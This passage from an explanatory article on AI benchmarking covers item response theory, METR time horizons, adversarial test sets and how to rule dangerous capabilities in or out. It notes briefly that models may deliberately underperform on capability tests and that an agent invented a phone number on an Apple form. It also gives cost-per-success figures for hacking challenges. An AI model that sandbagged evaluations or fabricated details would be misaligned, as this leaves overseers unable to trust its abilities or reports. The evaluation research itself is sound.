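The left side is the log odds of success, so moving from hard items to easier ones raises the log odds by *a* times the difference in difficulty.

Suppose that a model scores 12% on a hard set whose items all have difficulty 3, and that items in ordinary use have difficulty −1. The log odds of 12% are ln(0.12/0.88), or about −1.99. The difference in difficulty is 4, so the log odds in ordinary use are 4a − 1.99:

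| Discrimination a | Ability θ | Score on the hard set | Typical performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.98 | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 12% | 99.8% |

A score of 12% fits a model that fails half of its ordinary work and one that fails about one item in 400.

Researchers can narrow the range by using data from other models to estimate the discrimination *a* from how quickly success rises with ability. But the table assumes that hard and easy items have the same discrimination, and in practice it varies by item. The evaluator also has to put both groups of items on the same scale, which requires results from models that attempted both.

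Testing the model on a few ordinary items is usually simpler. With 20 items of difficulty −1, the expected number of correct answers is 10, 17.6 or almost exactly 20, depending on which row of the table is right. Even a test this small would nearly always rule out at least one of the three rows.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Which items are most informative depends on a model's ability, so no fixed test is best for every model. In 2025 Hofmann and colleagues introduced Fluid Benchmarking, which updates its estimate of the model's ability after each response, then picks the unused item that is most informative at that level. The next item tends to be harder after a correct answer and easier after an incorrect one.

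They fitted the two-parameter formula to the results of 102 language models on six popular benchmarks. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training, to see whether the method could track their progress. One measure of success was how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. They also measured how much the scores fluctuated from one point in training to the next. Lower numbers are better in every column:

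| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in ranking came from using estimated ability instead of the percentage correct. The choice of items mattered more for reducing fluctuation. With 500 random items, using estimated ability made the scores fluctuate slightly more.

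Fluid Benchmarking, which matches the test to each model, also did better than two existing hard versions of benchmarks, which make the test harder for every model. With the same number of items, its rank error was 14.0 against 15.9 for a hard version of ARC Challenge, and 8.3 against 14.5 for a hard version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Fluid Benchmarking rarely picks questions with wrong answer keys, because success on them has little to do with ability, so they have low discrimination. Random selections of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while Fluid Benchmarking's selections contained 0.01.

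The difficulty estimates are limited by the abilities of the 102 models used to fit them. If none of those models could answer certain items, the fitted formula gives those items the same difficulty, so it can't distinguish between stronger models that can answer them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly.

The study also tested whether the scores predicted ranks on other benchmarks, but it did not test whether they predicted success in everyday use. To estimate typical performance from an estimated ability, an evaluator would still need to know the difficulty and discrimination of everyday tasks.

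### Equal totals, different successes

A more basic limitation of the two-parameter formula is that it gives the model with the higher θ a better chance on every item. It therefore can't describe a pair in which one model is more reliable on easy items and the other solves more hard ones.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for such differences in the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven correct answers. OpenBuddy did better on questions about adjective order, while Smaug did better on logical deductions involving three objects. Someone choosing between them for either task would learn almost nothing from the totals.

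Some differences had more to do with the test's format than its subject. Two versions of the model Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 of 250 questions right on a task about humorous misspellings of names. But one did about 30 percentage points better than the other when the correct option was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C.

Luo and colleagues described such patterns by giving every model and item a position on a two-dimensional map. The predicted log odds of success are the model's overall level plus the item's easiness, minus the distance between the two positions. In a task about following directions, the items formed two separate groups on the map, 145 with the answer "No" and 105 with the answer "Yes".

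They then estimated how much each model's performance on particular answers, such as "Yes" or option A, contributed to its score. Two models whose totals differed by 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions when the researchers excluded that contribution. These examples were selected, and 1,348 models make more than 900,000 pairs, so such cases may be unusual. But these examples show that two models with the same estimated ability can have different typical performance.

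### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
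3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task in human time.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

If t is the length of a task and h is the horizon, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

This has the same form as the two-parameter formula, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR's original method gives each agent its own slope β, while the two-parameter formula gives each item its own discrimination.

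In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

For earlier models, the 80% horizon stayed at about a fifth of the 50% horizon. On a curve with that slope, making tasks five times shorter multiplies the odds of success by four. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 5.4 hours, 94% of those that take 65 minutes and 98.5% of those that take 13 minutes. An evaluator who knew how long people take to do the tasks in a particular use could estimate typical performance by averaging the success rates for tasks of those lengths, as long as the tasks were like METR's.

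The curve fits some task lengths better than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and let difficulty vary more freely with the time humans take. Difficulty rose overall but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

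A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives it the same few tasks every day may therefore see a success rate near 0% or 100%.

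Estimates are also imprecise when a test has too few tasks near a model's ability. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in METR's set of tasks, and the formula for information shows why easy successes provide little information about ability. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update added much longer tasks.

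Results near the top of the range also depend more on the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The human times are uncertain too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacked a reliable measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

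### From METR's tasks to other work

A time horizon depends on both the model and the set of tasks used to measure it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

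METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Much real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's judgment. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not to what someone who already knows the project could do. It also warns that a time horizon isn't how long an agent can work on its own, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

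The November update included some tasks that need more judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's figures suggest how large the gap can be. If its agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon on that work is probably around three hours. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's tasks, about nine times as long. The comparison is rough because the agents may use different models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons for the same models. The estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times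 as long as the horizon on Google's. But those estimates are extrapolated from scores on Epoch's capability index, which adds error.

Naam treats the gap as evidence that METR's chart is wrong. The chart could instead be accurate for METR's tasks but a poor guide to how agents perform on a company's research, which would fit METR's warnings. Either way, a manager who wants to know how often agents will finish a team's work should try them on a random sample of it.

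## Which items suit which claim

People base at least five kinds of claim on test results, and each kind needs different items. For example, a random sample of ordinary work would be a poor way to find out which of two leading models is better, or whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### One leading model is better than another

Hard items suit the claim that one leading model is better than another, because the best models get nearly all the easy items right. When two models take the same test, their scores differ only because of the items that exactly one of them solves. Suppose a test of 500 items has 16 of these. If the models were equally good, we would expect each to solve about eight. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would then occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A split of 12 to 4 would be weaker evidence, at about 8%.

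Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that models get harder to compare as scores approach the maximum. A rise from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of the errors, and so does a rise from 98% to 98.1%, but they estimate that detecting the smaller rise takes about a hundred times as many items. The factor is nearer ten if the models disagree on fewer items as their error rates fall. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models, and leaves out four because they were too saturated to give reliable rankings.

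Evaluators who want to separate closely ranked systems need new hard items, because deleting the easy items from an existing benchmark doesn't help. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, describes an analysis of the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A paired test couldn't separate any entry from the one ranked next to it. The analysts then kept only the problems that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The scores spread out and three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but the paired test still couldn't separate any of them.

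A significant difference shows that one model does better on items like those in the test. If the difference is not significant, the models may be equally good, or the test may be too small to show which is better. The usual mistake is to assume that the higher-scoring model will also make fewer errors in everyday use. On the grammar test M-GATE, Claude Fable 5 did clearly better than GPT-5.5 on hard sentences but had no lead on ordinary ones.

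Readers should also check whether either model helped to select the items. A panel member's vote matters only when the other members' results leave an item exactly at the threshold. The item is then kept if the member failed it and dropped if the member solved it, so voting can lower the member's score on those same responses but never raise it. Li measured the loss by drawing panels at random from stored results on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Voting lowered a member's score by about 4.1 percentage points on a panel of eight and 0.4 points on a panel of 96. A three-point lead over a model that sat on an eight-model panel may therefore be due entirely to that model's vote.

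### Users will be well served

A claim about how many mistakes users can expect from a model needs representative items. The usual error is to base this forecast on the score from a hard set, which makes the model look much worse than users will find it.

Even a representative average can hide a badly served group. Suppose that 5% of a help desk's questions are in Swahili, and that a model answers half of those correctly and 98% of the rest. Its overall score of 95.6% looks fine. The evaluator should report the Swahili score separately and preferably collect more Swahili questions, since a random sample of 400 contains only about 20.

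The scoring also has to match what users need. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that always guessing can raise a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions while making it worse at supporting clinical decisions.

Researchers tracking progress on a particular skill have reasons to avoid natural samples. Bowman and Dahl observe that ordinary text often tests factual knowledge more than the language skills researchers want to measure, and that the questions people ask a product depend on what they think it can do. Neither point matters to a company that wants to know how well its product will answer next month's questions.

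### A capability exists

One success on a hard item can show that a model can do something. If a model proves an open conjecture and a computer checks the proof, the model's earlier failures don't invalidate it. But the success must be unlikely to have happened by chance. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer shows almost nothing, while a correct guess at a 20-digit number is very unlikely. Evaluators also need to check that the model didn't find the solution online and that a person didn't supply the difficult step.

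Kapoor and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks are badly suited to finding the upper limit of what models can do. An agent may fail because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, and nobody can step in to help on hundreds of tasks. They recommend "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks in realistic conditions. People may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers then read the agent's logs closely.

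In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to publish a simple iPhone app. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had forgotten where its login details were. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

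The experiment shows that an agent could get an app into the store almost unaided in early 2026, but not that agents do this reliably or well. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such small experiments can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs than between agents.

Mistaking one success for reliability is common. One success in 20 attempts is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, at 95% confidence. People also make the reverse mistake of treating a low success rate as inability. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The company, which tests models on hacking challenges, gives two results for a leading model:

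| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

A rate of 1.7% sounds harmless, but many criminals could afford $224. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

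1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.017, a hundred attempts would cost about $381 and succeed at least once with probability 82%.

Such estimates can be very imprecise when successes are rare. For example, one success in 24 attempts would give the 4.16% in the table. If the figure came from that result, the true cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

The measure suits attackers who can try again cheaply and know at once when they have succeeded. Irregular points out that it is less useful when a failed attempt alerts the target. It also leaves out the cost of checking. If one response in a hundred is correct and an expert charges $50 to check each one, finding it costs about $5,000 in fees alone.

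### A dangerous capability is absent

Failure on hard items is weak evidence for this claim. Suppose that a model attempts 20 hard tasks and fails them all. If its chance of success on each is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20, which equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 14% on tasks of this kind. That isn't very reassuring, because someone who made 20 attempts at a success rate of 14% would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound falls to about 3% after 100 failures and 1% after 300.

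The bound also does not cover easier tasks. A model that succeeds on 10% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones would fail 20 hard tasks in a row about 12% of the time. If success on one of the easy tasks were enough to cause serious harm, an evaluator who used only hard tasks would have missed the danger.

Evaluators should instead use the easiest tasks that would suffice for harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could use such tasks in an inability argument, which tries to show that a system is safe because it can't do the harm in question. Their template covers hacking and has roughly these steps:

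1. Identify the least sophisticated ways in which the model could help cause harm. In one scenario, it enables a technical person who isn't a security expert to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
2. Choose test tasks that require the same abilities, such as exercises in breaking into practice systems.
3. Test the model in suitable settings, including with people using it, and compare the results with what an apprentice can do.
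4. List the ways in which the argument could be wrong.

If the model can't help with the simplest attacks, it probably can't help with more sophisticated ones. This reasoning covers only known kinds of attack, so the template adds monitoring after release to catch new ones.

An invented example shows why evaluators need easy tests to rule a capability out and hard tests to rule it in. The last two columns give the number by which each result multiplies the odds that the model has the capability:

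| Test | Pass rate with the capability | Pass rate without it | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than the harm requires | 95% | 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.1 |
| Harder than the harm requires | 20% | 0.1% | × 200 | × 0.8 |

If the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the capability is present, failure on the easy test lowers that probability to 9%, but failure on the hard test lowers it only to 44%.

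*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In its example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Real laboratory work is harder than the test, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert ability. A score above 60% is only slight evidence that the model has it.

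A threshold like this needs a margin for error. On a test of 48 questions, a model that would average 65% in the long run scores below 60% about one time in five.

The argument also depends on the choice of task. *Declare and Justify* (2024) explains that success on the test task must be necessary for the harm, since otherwise a model could fail the test and still cause the harm another way. This is especially hard to establish for AI systems that act on their own, because they may find methods that no person would use.

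Evaluators also have to try hard to draw out the ability. A model may fail because it refuses the request, lacks a tool, gets a poor prompt or deliberately underperforms. A modest change in prompting can matter a lot, as Codex's results on BIG-Bench Hard showed. Irregular recommends that evaluators state how much they spent on tasks the model never solved. A task still unsolved after $10,000 of computation is very different from one that the evaluator abandoned after $2.

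Anthropic's recent assessments show how this kind of argument gets harder to make as models improve. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company couldn't rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic considered a higher threshold, CB-2, and concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon.

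Even the easiest tasks that would be enough to cause this harm are hard, and judging the results may take experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the assessment depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The most recent automated test the reviewers knew of for the threshold was from May 2026 and covered RNA sequence design.

A model can also reach a threshold on a test that is too easy to show much about its capability. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that a version trained to be helpful without refusing scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. The card warns that the test appeared saturated and relied on simulation.

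In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicted that developers would at first argue that their models were unable to cause harm, and would later have to argue that the models wouldn't use dangerous capabilities to cause it. Anthropic's policy has moved in that direction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version tied each capability level to required safeguards, and that the company promised to pause if it couldn't provide them. *Section 2*, a summary of a later system card, says that the February 2026 revision puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for risk reports and outside review of them.

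### A system withstands opponents who choose the inputs

Opponents don't choose inputs at random. A random sample will probably miss a very rare failure, but an opponent who finds one can use it repeatedly. To support a claim that a system resists opponents, evaluators therefore have to search for failures and build on attacks that partly work. AI testing comes closest to cryptography when it tests this kind of claim.

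One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a system withstands every attack. A search that finds no failure shows only that the testers didn't find one with their methods and budget. A thousand independent attempts without success put one method's success rate below about 0.3%, but another method might work immediately. A report should therefore describe the testers' methods and how much effort they made.

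Relying on a fixed list of known attacks is a common mistake. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The result is good evidence of progress against the attacks in the benchmark, but real attackers can invent others.

The failure rate in a deliberate search for errors measures how easily people can fool a model, but some people mistake it for the error rate in ordinary use. On Dynabench, the website where people write items to fool a model, between 33% and 44% of the items in the first four tasks were confirmed model errors. Ordinary users would see far fewer errors.

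### The dispute over adversarial test sets

Researchers disagree about whether the items found by searching for a model's failures should also serve as a benchmark.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynabench* for testing models on items that people write to make them fail. Models had passed the human level on popular benchmarks within a few years, sometimes within one, but still failed simple examples. Kiela and colleagues consider the average case much less interesting than the worst case, which matters when people use models in critical systems. The test also stays difficult if people keep writing new items against the best current models.

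Bowman and Dahl agree that the usual benchmarks were broken but object to keeping only the items that a model fails. Doing so can remove from the test whole skills that the task requires, because the model has already mastered them. It also rewards developers for building models whose mistakes differ from that model's, even if they make just as many.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that absolute scores on tests built around a model's mistakes are meaningless as measures of ability. If a model ever makes a mistake, someone can build a test on which it scores zero. The same is possible for a careful person, because people disagree about borderline examples. Bowman cites papers that had used such scores to claim, for example, that language models ignore negation, and argues that if researchers keep understating what models can do, the people who use those models will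 stop believing researchers' warnings about real harms.

Kiela and colleagues answered several of these objections. Item writers could work against several models, so that the items depended less on one model's quirks. Evaluators could add natural examples and keep testing on earlier rounds, so that models didn't lose old skills. They conceded that they couldn't account for future models and that the items were expensive. Adversarial NLI cost about $1 per item, against 50 to 64 cents per item for two ordinary sets.

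Bowman and Dahl would allow competitions, alongside ordinary tests, in which people compare how hard it is to find valid failures in several systems. In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman also endorsed adversarial items for training, analysing models and comparing the robustness of a known group of them. Bowman still called the method "unfixably broken" for making benchmarks, and advised builders to collect smaller hard sets by choosing the relevant skills, sampling them carefully and checking every item.

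Both sides would therefore run adversarial and ordinary tests together. They still disagree about whether the adversarial score means anything on its own, and the answer seems to differ for rankings and absolute scores.

For rankings, the evidence from 2026 partly supports Kiela and colleagues. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps only tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved, and Li found no clear reversals between its rankings and those from the full set. Li also studied the questions from MMLU, an academic test, that remained in MMLU-Pro after its builders removed those that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. Among 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the remaining questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is normal for a random subset of that size.

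But models related to the panel were still at a disadvantage. When Li added descendants of the panel models, 36 pairs clearly reversed, and in every case the system that fell behind came from the Llama 2 line, which had held four of the eight votes. Larger panels reduced the effect of each member's own vote but didn't remove the effect of its relatives' votes. These results come from filtering existing questions, and writing new ones against a model may distort rankings more.

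Bowman's objection to absolute scores still holds. For example, a reader who saw only the M-GATE scores on selected sentences would badly misjudge how well the models handle ordinary sentences.

### What to disclose about a hard set

Readers can't interpret a score on a hard set without knowing how the builders chose the items. An adequate report would include five kinds of information, illustrated here for an invented test:

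| Information | Invented example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Kept 500 of 4,000 questions, each failed by at least three of five models | How unusual the questions are |
| Panel | Five named models, two from the same company | Which scores the selection may have lowered |
| Rerun scores | The panel models average 21% on new attempts | How many of the original failures were bad luck |
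| Key-error rate | Experts found 4 wrong keys in a random 100 | The highest score that a perfect model could expect |
| Paired typical set | The panel models average 88% on 300 ordinary questions | How the models do when nobody selects for failure |

The selection rule should cover ties and any later human review. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who use only part of a test to say how they chose that part. They also want developers to report the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results, and an example item with a note on whether its difficulty is typical.

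Li recommends naming the panel members and their model lines, and publishing their results on each item. Comparisons should list those models and their relatives separately. Reports should also state whether the scored responses are the same ones used to decide which items to keep. On BigCodeBench, panel members lost about 4.1 points when scored on the responses used for selection, but only 1.2 when Li scored them on a different prompt format.

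Selection concentrates wrong keys, so the key-error rate has to be measured on the finished set. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined a collection that tests how well models judge which of two responses is better. The audit flagged 8 of the 45 items (17.8%) in the MT-Bench-Hard subset as suspect, compared with 4.0% to 6.7% in neighbouring subsets. Some of the MT-Bench-Hard keys seem to reflect GPT-4's preference for longer responses. A flag doesn't prove that a key is wrong, and with so few items the true rate could be from about 8% to 32%. In the invented test, 4 errors in 100 would likewise fit a rate between 1% and 10%.

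Bowman proposes that anyone who cites a model's failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

The typical set is the easiest item on the list to get wrong. If the builders use leftover questions that the panel mostly answered correctly, the set will be too easy. They can avoid this by setting aside a random sample of candidates before testing any model on them. But if the writers were trying to produce difficult questions, even the unfiltered candidates will be harder than ordinary work, and the typical set should come from real use instead.
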